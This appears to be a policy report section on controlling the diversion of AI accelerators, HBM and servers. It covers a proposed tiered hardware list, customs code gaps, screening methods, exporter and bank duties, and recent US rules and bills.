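Complete servers belong on the list, with the same rank as the accelerators inside them. Accelerators are often shipped inside servers, and a server with eight H100s has a combined TPP of more than 126,000. The CHPL puts computer processing units in tier 3.A, two tiers below the processors they contain, which may make sense for missiles because Russian engineers want the parts. On an AI list, the same ranking would give smugglers an obvious way to move their goods into a tier that officers check less often. The American rules avoid this by classifying several kinds of computer and other equipment by the chips inside them. An empty server case can stay off the list because it is ordinary computer equipment.

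Chipmaking tools are a harder case. A lithography machine can help produce accelerators for years, so a country that imported enough tools could make its own accelerators without their appearing in any count. That is a serious reason to track the tools, but the ones that matter are difficult to recognise at a border. One American entry covers etching equipment that can cut features more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, which an officer can't see from the outside of a crate. Manufacturers usually know where the largest tools are, because there are few of them and the manufacturer's engineers have to install and maintain them, but spare parts and smaller tools are easier to lose track of.

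Chipmaking tools such as lithography machines would fit better in a separate annex than in a tier. Their manufacturers could declare each sale, and inspectors could visit the factories that use them. Diverted accelerators can be in use within weeks, while a diverted tool may take years to produce any accelerators, so ranking the two against each other would repeat the problem the CHPL has with plugs and machining centres.

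### An illustrative list

The table gives one possible version of a priority AI hardware list. It uses the American measures because companies already calculate them. Its thresholds differ because the American ones determine whether a chip needs a licence, while a priority list has to sort hardware that is already under some control.

| Tier | Hardware | Main reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data-centre accelerators with a TPP of 15,000 or more, and servers and boards that contain them; HBM stacks not yet built into another chip | Few makers, no easy substitute, little innocent trade |
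| 2 | Other data-centre accelerators that 3A090 covers or that contain HBM, and servers and boards with them; switches and chips made only to link accelerators | Powerful in large numbers, or of no use without accelerators |
| 3 | The fastest general-purpose network cards, switches and optical modules | Needed for training, but common in ordinary data centres |

The line at a TPP of 15,000 puts the H100 and all stronger chips in tier 1. An officer with time to open only one crate should choose the one with H100s, but a line at 4,800 would put H100s in the same tier as much weaker chips, including some gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300.

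This line would cause an argument, since American negotiators could reasonably complain that it favours their rival. Published estimates of the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C imply a TPP of roughly 12,500, which would put it in tier 2, while the equivalent American products sit in tier 1. The difference would matter little at the border as long as Huawei sells almost nothing abroad. If Huawei began exporting in volume, the parties should lower the line.

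Loose HBM stacks should rank above tier 2 because of how they are traded, even though they do no computing by themselves. They should travel from three manufacturers to a small number of packaging plants, so a shipment to anywhere else needs an explanation. Inspecting such a shipment costs little and is unlikely to bother an innocent buyer. HBM already built into an accelerator counts as part of the accelerator, as it does under the American rule.

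Tier 2 includes the words "or that contain HBM" to catch chips like the H20, which fall below every numerical limit in 3A090. A designer can reduce a chip's speed by a few per cent to get under a threshold, but removing the HBM would ruin the chip for most AI work. The American rules also take HBM into account. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090 unless they can show otherwise. One way to do so is to show that the transistor count is low enough, and the limit is higher for chips without HBM. The HBM test in tier 2 would also catch a few supercomputer processors and specialised programmable chips, but their numbers are small enough that this seems tolerable.

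Switches made only to link accelerators, such as Nvidia's NVLink switches, have the same rank as weaker accelerators because nobody buys them for another purpose. A company that imports them but has declared no accelerators probably has undeclared ones or expects to get some.

That reasoning doesn't work for the general-purpose equipment in tier 3. Banks, telephone companies and video services also buy fast switches, so officers who stopped every shipment would annoy many customers and find very little. The reason to keep the tier is that it helps analysts, more than customs officers, by letting them compare purchases with declarations. Large training clusters often have about one fast network card per accelerator. If a company declares 1,000 accelerators and buys 8,000 of the fastest cards, someone should ask what the other 7,000 are for. The company may have a good answer, but asking takes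 less work than opening crates.

### Weaker chips in large numbers

Any ranking by the strength of individual chips gives buyers a reason to use more of the weaker ones. BIS's density test partly addresses this. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but paragraph a would still cover it because its density would still be 19.4. If the designer cut the H100 into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, just below 1,600, and none of the processor thresholds would apply.

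Substituting weaker chips requires more power and equipment, however. Matching the total TPP of 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s. At rated power (700 watts per H100 and 400 per H20), the H20s would draw roughly 27 megawatts instead of 7, and the owner would need far more servers, cables and floor space. Huawei has shown that some buyers will accept this. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend chips and can do more total arithmetic than Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the time, but uses about four times the power. That may be an acceptable trade-off in a country with plenty of electricity.

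The penalty is also smaller for running a finished model than for training one. The speed of generating text often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can multiply, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100. Ranking chips by TPP alone would therefore underrate some of them, and BIS seems to have recognised this. Its January 2026 policy for sales to China limits total memory bandwidth, to 6,500 gigabytes per second, as well as TPP.

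The better way to deal with large numbers of weak chips is to add up their performance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the American rule of November 2026 does this for some foreign data centres, with a threshold of 12 million TPP across a site or a group of linked sites. That equals about 758 H100s. But the rule applies only to chips that the existing controls already cover, so a building full of chips just under those controls' thresholds would escape it. An AI agreement could count every data-centre accelerator towards the total, whatever its tier, and use the tiers to guide inspections.

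### Thresholds and faster chips

The 4,800 threshold made the A100 a controlled chip in 2022. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. Nvidia's published speeds for the B300 imply a TPP above 50,000, more than ten times the threshold.

An old threshold still covers every powerful new chip, but it gradually covers ordinary ones too. If the tier 1 threshold of an AI list stayed at 15,000 for ten years, the tier might fill up with workstation cards, and officers would again be choosing crates to inspect at random.

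BIS has responded to faster chips by adding higher thresholds while keeping the old one, a TPP of 4,800. The January policy opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000, naming the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, calculated the same way as for the H100, so the new threshold appears to have been set to fit products already on sale. Governments can also schedule increases in advance. The American rule does this for chips without HBM, with a transistor limit of 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A schedule saves governments from negotiating each increase, but they have to predict the pace of progress and may get it wrong.

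The tier 1 threshold should rise as chips on the market get faster, because it is used to direct scarce inspections. The floor of tier 2 should not change until there is evidence that the chips near it no longer matter. Developers keep finding ways to train and run models with less computing, so a chip that is slow by market standards may still be capable of work that the agreement is meant to limit.

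## Describing the items so that others can recognise them

A customs declaration gives a code, a short description, a weight and a value, but not a chip's TPP. Officers therefore could not use a tier of "accelerators with a TPP of 15,000 or more" until someone translated it into terms that appear on the declaration. The four partners translated their own list into six-digit HS codes, which are easy to look up but describe goods very broadly.

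### Why the partners used six digits

More than 190 administrations use the Harmonized System, which covers over 98 per cent of the world's traded goods, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). Countries can add digits to its six-digit codes. The EU uses eight digits for exports and Germany eleven for imports, according to *HS 2028*, a guide from the customs software company AEB. Six digits are therefore the most detail that an exporter in Rotterdam and a customs officer in Almaty share. The partners could publish 50 six-digit codes without asking anyone to change a form, and countries outside the group could start screening for them the same day.

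The codes are less useful to banks than to customs officers. S&P Global's *U.S. FinCEN & BIS High Priority Items List* (2023) compared the nine top codes with American bills of lading, which are carriers' receipts for cargo, and found little match between the official descriptions and the shippers' wording. Few trade documents gave an HS code. Shippers seldom called a transceiver module by that name, and a search for "capacitor" also returned start capacitors for electric motors. A freight forwarder who files the export declaration will have the code, but a bank that sees only an invoice may not.

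### HS codes and control numbers

The HS code 8542.31 covers both EAR99 microcontrollers and accelerators under 3A090. Conversely, a single H100 falls under several HS codes as it moves through assembly. The bare chip has the HS code 8542.31 and the control number 3A090. When a factory mounts it on a board, the HS code becomes 8473.30, at least in American practice, and the control number becomes 4A090, which covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain such chips. When the board goes into a server, the HS code changes again, normally to 8471.50, but the control number stays 4A090.

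So no table can convert HS codes into control numbers or the reverse. It can only list which control numbers may fall under each HS code. BIS made such a list only for the CHPL as a whole, not for each code, and its 27 control numbers leave out 4A090, although servers fall under a listed code. The omission hardly matters for Russia, because everything under the 50 codes needs a licence anyway. Under an AI agreement, however, the control number might be the only way to distinguish a monitored server from an ordinary one.

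### Where AI hardware falls in the customs codes

The table shows where AI hardware is likely to fall if the exporter declares it honestly.

| Hardware as shipped | Likely HS code | Tier on the CHPL |
|---|---|---|
| Bare accelerator chip | 8542.31 | 1 |
| Loose HBM stack | 8542.32 | 1 |
| Network switch or network card | 8517.62 | 2 |
| Server, or a board that includes a central processor | 8471.50 | 3.A |
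| Separate accelerator unit that plugs into a server | 8471.80 (or 8471.50) | 4.A |
| Accelerator board without a central processor | 8473.30 | Not listed |

The last row is a serious gap, since accelerators are often shipped as boards. The code 8473.30 covers parts and accessories of computers, and a recent case shows why accelerator boards belong there. In 2021 Atlas Power imported Nvidia boards for mining cryptocurrency, built around a GPU of the same design as the A100's. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (Wang, 2026), the US Court of International Trade held that the boards were parts of a computer because they could do nothing unless plugged into a machine with a central processor. An ordinary accelerator board also needs such a machine to work.

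American customs officers accepted 8473.30 when the boards arrived, but in court the government argued for 8543.90, a leftover category for parts of electrical machines, which is not on the CHPL either. The court ruled more than four years after the imports. If the American government can change its position on the code for an Nvidia board, an honest exporter in Malaysia could easily choose a different code.

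Small differences in a product can move it on or off the list. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) assigned that product to 8473.30. But the agency's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) put a board under 8471.50, which is on the list. The board's main chip, from AMD, combines a graphics processor with a central processor. By the same logic, Nvidia's boards with both an accelerator and a central processor may fall under a listed code while its plain accelerator boards do not.

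Taking a machine apart can also change its customs code. The American company SambaNova planned to import the chassis of an AI accelerator from China and install the processors, memory and interface cards later. U.S. Customs and Border Protection accepted in *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) that the working machine would count as a unit of a computer, under heading 8471, but ruled that the chassis without those components was only a part, under 8473.30. SambaNova had asked openly and had ordinary commercial reasons, but a smuggler could ship a server in pieces to change its code in the same way.

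The partners probably left 8473.30 off the CHPL because it covers parts for every kind of computer, so listing it would have flagged a huge amount of trade while doing little to hinder missile production. A priority list for AI hardware would have to include it. The list would need all six codes in the table, and perhaps also 8471.49, for computers that cross the border as complete systems.

American rulings don't bind other countries, so the parties to an AI agreement would want a common classification for accelerator boards. They could get one from the Harmonized System Committee, which decides classification questions for the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body that runs the system. The committee normally meets twice a year and decides by simple majority, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026).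 In September 2025 it adopted 17 classification opinions and 29 other classification decisions. These stand unless a country asks for a re-examination within about two months. An opinion could put every accelerator board under the same code, but it could not make that code narrower.

### The next edition of the Harmonized System

Narrower codes require a new edition of the Harmonized System. The next edition takes effect on 1 January 2028, adding 428 subheadings and deleting 172, according to the World Customs Organization's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026). Governments cannot count on it to include a separate code for AI chips. The World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* describes new codes for vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste, among other things, but does not mention AI chips. The European Commission's 2025 proposal lists "semiconductors and transducers"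 among the products affected, but that category could cover anything from sensors to processors.

The plastic waste codes are an encouraging precedent because they follow the categories of an international treaty, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. But the treaty's 186 parties adopted their rules on plastic waste in 2019, according to Freight News' *HS 2028 introduces new tariff subheadings for plastic waste movements*, so customs officers will have waited about nine years for matching codes.

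AEB expects the following edition in 2033. A single country can block an amendment by objecting within six months, and many countries are slow to adopt those that pass. By the World Customs Organization's count in February 2026, 40 of the 163 parties to the system had adopted the 2022 edition after its official start.

Any new code should therefore describe accelerators by a lasting feature, such as HBM. A TPP threshold that negotiators chose in 2027 would be badly out of date by 2033.

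### Other ways to identify the hardware

Several other identifiers are more precise than a six-digit code, but fewer people can read them or they are easier to falsify.

| Identifier | What it can single out | Who can read it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer national code | A narrower type of product, such as GPUs | Customs and traders in that country | Other countries divide the same code differently |
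| Control number | Chips above a performance limit | Exporters and licensing officials | Nobody can check it by looking at the chip |
| Model and part number | One product | Anyone with the invoice or the box | New models, new names and vague descriptions |
| Price or weight | Unusually expensive goods | Anyone with the declaration | False values, and other expensive goods |
| Serial number | One accelerator | The manufacturer, and anyone it gives access to its records | Someone usually has to open the crate first |

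**Longer national codes.** In July 2024 the United States split 8542.31 into 13 ten-digit codes (International Trade Today, *ITC Issues Semiannual Revision to 2024 HTS*, 2024). The new codes separate 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit controllers from central processors, programmable chips and GPUs. The GPU code therefore excludes microcontrollers, but it still covers both gaming chips and accelerators. Google's accelerators are not GPUs, so they would presumably go under another code, such as the one for "other" processors. The split also applies only to bare chips.

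National codes are at least quick to change. The EU revises its seventh and eighth digits every year, so the parties to an AI agreement could agree on a subdivision for accelerators and add it to their own tariffs without waiting for 2033. This would work only among the parties, because customs officers in other countries would still see six digits.

**Control numbers.** A control number draws the line in the right place, by performance, but 3A090 is an American number and other governments have their own control lists. A customs officer also can't verify it without the chip's specifications. The United States has nonetheless found a way to put performance limits into an ordinary customs filing. A proclamation in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain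 AI chips from 15 January 2026. It applies to goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 that contain a chip within one of two ranges:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second;
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

The proclamation names no products, but Nvidia's H200 fits the first range and AMD's MI325X fits the second. The importer declares the usual HS code and adds an extra heading. The filing instructions in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* list one heading for goods within the ranges, another for goods outside them, and seven for exempt uses such as large American data centres.

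An AI agreement could copy this method. Everyone who ships goods under a broad code would have to state whether the goods contain a listed accelerator. A smuggler who lied would be making a specific false statement, which is easier to prosecute than a vague description. But the ranges are too narrow to copy. A B300 is far more powerful than an H200, yet it falls outside both ranges and goes under the same heading as a laptop part. A list for an AI agreement would need a minimum with no upper limit.

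**Models and part numbers.** S&P Global found brand names such as NVIDIA and AMD in bills of lading, though the official descriptions of the codes do not use them. A list of models would give banks and forwarders words they can search for. It would have to include servers under their makers' names, since an invoice for a Dell PowerEdge XE9680 may not mention the eight accelerators inside. Manufacturers could supply part numbers before each product goes on sale, and the list's publishers could issue updates every month.

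A list of models needs a carefully worded general definition to cover products that nobody has added yet. Atlas Power also claimed a tariff exemption for "graphics processing modules", arguing that the phrase covered all GPUs. The court disagreed, because the exemption was for boards that put images on a screen and Nvidia had disabled that function. If an AI list described its items as graphics processors, a smuggler's lawyer could use the court's reasoning to argue that the list excludes any accelerator without a display output. A definition based on arithmetic and memory would avoid this problem.

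**Price and weight.** Value per kilogram is a poor test for chips. An H100 card costs very roughly $30,000 and weighs a little over a kilogram, but a server with eight of them might cost $300,000 and weigh 130 kilograms, or about $2,300 a kilogram. A $2 microcontroller that weighs a third of a gram comes to $6,000 a kilogram, so a limit of $5,000 a kilogram would flag the microcontroller and miss the server.

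Price per item separates them much better. The list would still need more than one price limit, because a loose HBM stack costs hundreds of dollars rather than thousands. The bigger weakness is that the shipper states the price. Many countries charge no duty on chips and computers, so an understated price loses them no revenue, and their customs services have little reason to check it.

Serial numbers are the most precise identifier, but they help least in choosing which crates to open, because ordinary customs declarations don't include them. Once a crate is open, an officer who could look up the number in a shared register would learn within minutes whether the accelerator was supposed to be somewhere else, such as a data centre in Norway. A smuggler can peel off the label, but a missing label on a $30,000 product is itself suspicious.

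### A worked example of screening

The following numbers are invented to show how the identifiers compare. Suppose that in one month traders send 90,000 lawful shipments through a transshipment hub under the six codes. Smugglers send another 20 shipments of diverted accelerators. They declare two of these under unrelated codes, where the list cannot catch them, and the other 18 under the right codes as follows:

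- seven give the true model and the true price;
- two give the true model but a false, low price;
- five give a vague description, such as "computer parts", but the true price;
- four give a vague description and a low price.

Among the lawful shipments, 1,800 contain items worth at least $5,000 each, and 450 have documents that name a listed model. Of those 450, 440 also meet the $5,000 price floor. The other ten fall below it, perhaps because their accelerators are faulty and being sent for repair.

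| Shipments flagged | Lawful | Diverted, out of 20 | Lawful per diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All under the six codes | 90,000 | 18 | 5,000 |
| Price of $5,000 or more per item | 1,800 | 12 | 150 |
| Listed model | 450 | 9 | 50 |
| Listed model or high price | 1,810 | 14 | 129 |
| Listed model and high price | 440 | 7 | 63 |
| Listed model but low price | 10 | 2 | 5 |

If officers can open 50 crates a month and choose at random from everything under the six codes, they will find about one diverted shipment every eight years. If they choose only from shipments that name a listed model, they will find about one a month. The model list misses more than half of the diverted shipments, but that is worth accepting for an office that can do so few inspections. A bank with software that can check thousands of documents might prefer to flag any shipment with a listed model or a high price, which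 catches 14 of the 20 diverted shipments.

Requiring both a listed model and a high price is worse than using the model list alone. Nearly all honest shippers of accelerators state a high price, so the extra condition removes only ten lawful shipments, along with the two whose smugglers lied about the price. A better approach is to look for listed models with a low stated price. If officers open all 12 of these crates first, and then choose the other 38 from the remaining shipments of listed models, they will find between two and three diverted shipments a month.

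Smugglers would adapt by leaving out the model. The parties could respond by requiring exporters to name the model of every item above the price floor. In the example, 1,360 lawful shipments are above the floor but aren't declared as a listed model. If the exporters of 1,300 of these complied by naming some other product, officers would be left with 60 lawful shipments and five diverted ones with no model named, or 12 lawful shipments for each diverted one. A smuggler could still declare a false model, but an officer who opened the crate could check it against the label.

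## What companies, banks and governments do with listed goods

Customs officers are among the last people who can stop a diverted shipment. By the time it reaches them, an exporter has accepted the order and a bank has usually handled some of the money. BIS therefore addresses the CHPL to manufacturers, distributors and resellers, and to the banks, freight forwarders and transport companies that serve them.

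A hypothetical sale shows what companies, banks and governments can each do. A distributor in Texas receives an order for 5,000 microcontrollers at $12 each from a trading company in Almaty, Kazakhstan, that opened in June 2023. The chips fall under HS code 8542.31, which is in the CHPL's top tier. They are classified as EAR99, so the distributor can normally ship them to Kazakhstan without a licence, but anyone who sends them on to Russia needs one.

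### The exporter's questions

BIS recommends that exporters of goods under the nine top codes ask the customer for a written certification before shipping. *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that BIS published a sample form and described the information to request. In such a certification, the buyer typically names the final user, states what the goods are for and promises not to send them to Russia. BIS suggests using the form to fill any gaps in the end-user statements that many exporters already collect, not to replace them.

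The Almaty company can lie on the form, and a firm set up to supply Russian factories will do so. But the lie has to be specific, which makes it easier to check. If the company names a washing-machine factory as the final user, the distributor can call the factory and ask whether it is expecting 5,000 microcontrollers.

The form also affects the distributor's legal position. Under the American regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer knowledge from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts. A distributor that ships to a customer who left the final user blank on the form will find it hard to claim that it suspected nothing. The distributor's legal exposure may matter more than the buyer's promise, because the distributor has staff and assets in the United States, while the trading company may have closed by the time anyone investigates.

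But no law requires the distributor to use the form. Probably only careful exporters adopt it, so it may have the least effect on careless ones, who pose the greatest risk.

Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which were not among the four governments that drew up the list, joined the United States and Britain in guidance that identified the same nine codes, according to Kelley Drye. An exporter in Sydney can therefore start from the same short list as one in Texas.

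### The bank and the payment

The distributor's bank usually sees much less than the distributor does. In most international trade the buyer transfers the money, and the bank sees two names, an amount and perhaps an invoice number. If the buyer uses a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents the right shipping documents, bank staff also see a description of the goods.

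American officials have told banks which customers to look at. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, collects banks' reports of suspicious payments. BIS lists three joint publications with FinCEN on the subject: an alert in June 2022, a supplement on the nine top codes in May 2023, and a notice in November 2023 on the evasion of American export controls worldwide.

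The May 2023 supplement described several warning signs that a bank can find in its own records. One is a new customer that trades in goods under the nine codes, is based in a country outside the coalition that controls exports to Russia, and was set up after the invasion of February 2022. Another is an older customer that started buying such goods only after the invasion. The Almaty company fits the first description, but so would an honest firm set up to serve a growing market.

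If the bank's staff become suspicious, the process runs as follows.

1. They look through the customer's other payments. Money from an unrelated company in Hong Kong, for example, would make the order look worse.
2. They file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, generally within 30 days of noticing the problem. American banks must do this for suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, whatever the goods.
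3. They include a key term that FinCEN and BIS have agreed on, so that export-control investigators can find the report among the millions that banks file each year.
4. They keep the report secret from the customer, and decide separately whether to go on serving it.

In 2023 FinCEN published an analysis of more than 300 such reports, filed over about a year. The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity related to Russia and export controls. They averaged about $3 million each, so banks seem to have reported patterns of trade more often than single sales the size of the Almaty order.

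A report will rarely stop the shipment that prompted it, because chips can reach Almaty by air long before the 30 days are over. It is more useful against the buyer's next order, since BIS might add the buyer to its Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations that exporters cannot supply without a licence, or customs officers might inspect the buyer's next shipment.

The delay would do more harm with AI hardware. A missile factory needs a steady supply of microcontrollers, so investigators who miss one shipment have a good chance of catching a later one. But a buyer who receives 2,000 smuggled accelerators in one consignment may not need another for years. Banks would therefore have to examine large payments for accelerators before releasing them, which is slower and costs more than reviewing them afterwards.

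### The border and the country beyond it

Before the microcontrollers leave Texas, the distributor or its freight forwarder files an export declaration with the code, the value and the buyer's name. Customs officers can compare these with the Entity List, earlier shipments and any intelligence about the buyer. A tier 1 code does not make the shipment unusual by itself, but an officer might hold the crate and ask the distributor for its certification if the buyer is also a recently founded trading company and the destination is known for re-exports to Russia.

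American law still applies to the resale of the microcontrollers after they arrive in Almaty, but the United States has no officers on the road to Russia, so it has to ask Kazakhstan for help. This is a lot to ask, because to stop the microcontrollers the Kazakh government would have to watch a border that it had agreed to keep open. Kazakhstan and Russia both belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union, and goods normally move between its members without customs checks.

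A short list of codes makes such requests more practical. A government that refuses to join the sanctions may still agree to block a few dozen types of goods, and its customs service can enter the codes in its computer system, which it could not do with a general request to "prevent sanctions evasion". The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Türkiye had done much the same under American pressure, blocking exports to Russia of American-made goods in the listed categories.

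The partners can also threaten a hub that refuses to cooperate. In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to ban the export of particular goods to a country that persistently fails to stop their re-export to Russia. Such a ban would also hurt lawful buyers there, so it works best as a threat the EU never has to carry out.

### How binding the list is in each partner

EU law requires some of what BIS only recommends. The EU copied the CHPL into an annex of Regulation 833/2014, its main law on trade with Russia, and imposed legal obligations related to the goods listed there.

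Article 12g of the regulation, adopted in December 2023, requires a European exporter that sells listed goods to a buyer outside the EU to include a contract term forbidding the buyer to re-export them to Russia or for use there. The contract must also contain adequate remedies for a breach, such as a financial penalty or a right to cancel. An exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authorities. The article also covers some goods that are not on the CHPL, including aircraft parts and firearms, but exempts sales to partner countries such as the United States and Japan.

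A penalty may not deter a determined smuggler. Suppose the Almaty company buys the chips for $60,000 and resells them to a Russian customer for $120,000, and the contract sets a penalty of half the purchase price. Even after paying the penalty, the company makes $30,000. Because the clause is a private promise, the exporter also has to discover the breach and enforce the contract itself, perhaps in a Kazakh court against a company with no money. The clause probably does more good by giving the exporter clear grounds to cancel later deliveries.

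Article 12gb, adopted in June 2024 and applicable since 26 December 2024, requires sellers of listed goods to assess the risk that the goods will end up in Russia, keep the assessment in writing and up to date, and adopt procedures to reduce the risk, in proportion to the size of the business. They must also make sure that foreign companies they control do the same. A seller in Rotterdam that never considered where its microcontrollers might go would therefore break EU law even if they all stayed in Almaty, whereas the same failure by a seller in Texas would not be an offence by itself.

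| Partner | Duties that apply to exporters because a good is on the CHPL | Binding rules behind the list |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A contract clause against re-export to Russia and a written risk assessment | Export bans in Regulation 833/2014 |
| United States | None, only recommended checks and a sample certification | Licence requirements, banks' reporting duties and the threat of sanctions on foreign banks |
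| United Kingdom | None, only guidance | Trade sanctions in the Russia Regulations |
| Japan | Apparently none | Export bans under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |

Britain relies mainly on persuasion. The UK government says that businesses have a key role in keeping the goods out of Russia, and its separate guidance on evasion recommends checks similar to those the EU requires.

Japan, too, seems to treat the list mainly as a warning to exporters. Its economy ministry can also inform a company that a particular sale to a third country needs a licence. In June 2024 Japan banned exports to organisations outside Russia, including some in China, that it accused of helping Russia evade sanctions.

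The four governments have agreed on which goods to watch but not on what a seller must do about them, which gives a dishonest buyer some choice. If a seller in Rotterdam insists on a contract clause, the Almaty company can try one in Texas or Osaka. If an AI agreement had the same gap, smugglers would buy from sellers in whichever member required the fewest checks.

### The threat to foreign banks

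American reporting duties don't bind the Almaty company's own bank. But Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023, allows the US Treasury to impose sanctions on foreign banks that handle significant transactions involving Russia's military-industrial base, including sales of certain goods to Russia. The Treasury's list of those goods, which includes machine tools, bearings and electronic test equipment, partly overlaps with the CHPL.

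The Treasury can freeze the bank's American assets or bar it from holding accounts at American banks, which it needs to make payments in dollars. These penalties are called secondary sanctions because they apply to foreigners whose dealings may have no other connection with the United States. The order does not require the Treasury to show that the bank knew what it was financing. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of the military-industrial base to include everyone it had blocked under its main order on Russia, including Russia's largest banks.

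The threat is powerful because a bank gains little from any one payment. If it charges half a per cent on the $60,000 order, it earns $300. It will not risk its access to the dollar for that, or spend much time checking whether the microcontrollers are really for washing machines, because refusing the payment is cheaper. The threat can therefore stop smuggling that customs officers would have missed, but it can stop lawful trade just as easily.

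No comparable order appears to apply to banks that finance the diversion of AI chips. Including one in an AI agreement would be awkward, because the banks might be based in other member countries. China would be very unlikely to join an agreement that let the US Treasury decide which Chinese banks had broken it. Members could instead require their own banks to check payments for listed hardware and report suspicious ones to a national authority.

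### Existing controls on AI chips

If the company in Almaty had ordered H100s, the distributor would have needed an American licence even though the chips would stay in Kazakhstan. In this respect, controls on AI chips are already much tighter than those on most CHPL goods.

Under a rule of 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in all five countries if the exporter reports the sales. A Malaysian-owned data centre outside Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a licence for chips that an American-owned one next door can receive without one. This distinction may be a reasonable guess about risk, but Malaysia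 would have good reason to reject it in a shared list.

The rule also covers rented computing power, previously a large exception. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's summary, traces the exception to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import accelerators could therefore legally rent them in another country.

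Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must check their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

Some details of the rule bear on how a shared list might work:

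- **Later changes of use.** An owner may need a licence years after the original purchase if it starts renting to a restricted customer. A check at the border could not catch this.
- **Existing customers.** Data centres that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- **Exempt work.** The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for online shoppers. Officials have to know what the chips are doing to apply this exemption.
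- **Memory.** The data-centre control leaves out loose HBM, as Morrison Foerster explain. This makes sense, since nobody can rent out a memory stack by itself, but an agreement would need some other rule for HBM.

In May 2025 BIS published guidance for companies on preventing the diversion of advanced chips, with warning signs much like those in its advice on Russia. These include a customer that bought no such chips before the American controls of October 2022, and a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run them.

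The question about power is especially useful because the answer is hard to fake. 1,000 H100s can draw 700 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. A buyer whose building has a 200-kilowatt connection will have to put most of them somewhere else. There is no such test for microcontrollers, because a factory can keep them on a shelf.

BIS attaches conditions to licences for selling certain chips to China. Its January 2026 policy, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity that customers in the United States receive. The Chinese recipient must also screen its customers to keep prohibited ones from using the chips remotely.

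In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns governments that if a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require licences for its chip purchases or downgrade its status in the export-control system. The EU has made a similar threat over re-exports to Russia. Some hubs have already acted. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin.

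### The bills in Congress

Most of these controls depend on what buyers tell sellers. Three bills before the US Congress would add more controls, and one would make companies verify where chips are after delivery.

The bills are not yet law, but they have moved quickly. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for secure AI, gave at least a couple of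 the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing. The odds are probably better than that with Scott's approval, although the White House had not commented on the measures as of November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026).

The Chip Security Act deals with chip location. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone has diverted the chip.

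The department could choose from several kinds of mechanism, including inspections, statements by the owner and location signals. With location signals, a chip answers a message from a computer at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the answer within ten milliseconds of sending its message, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, since a poor connection would also cause one.

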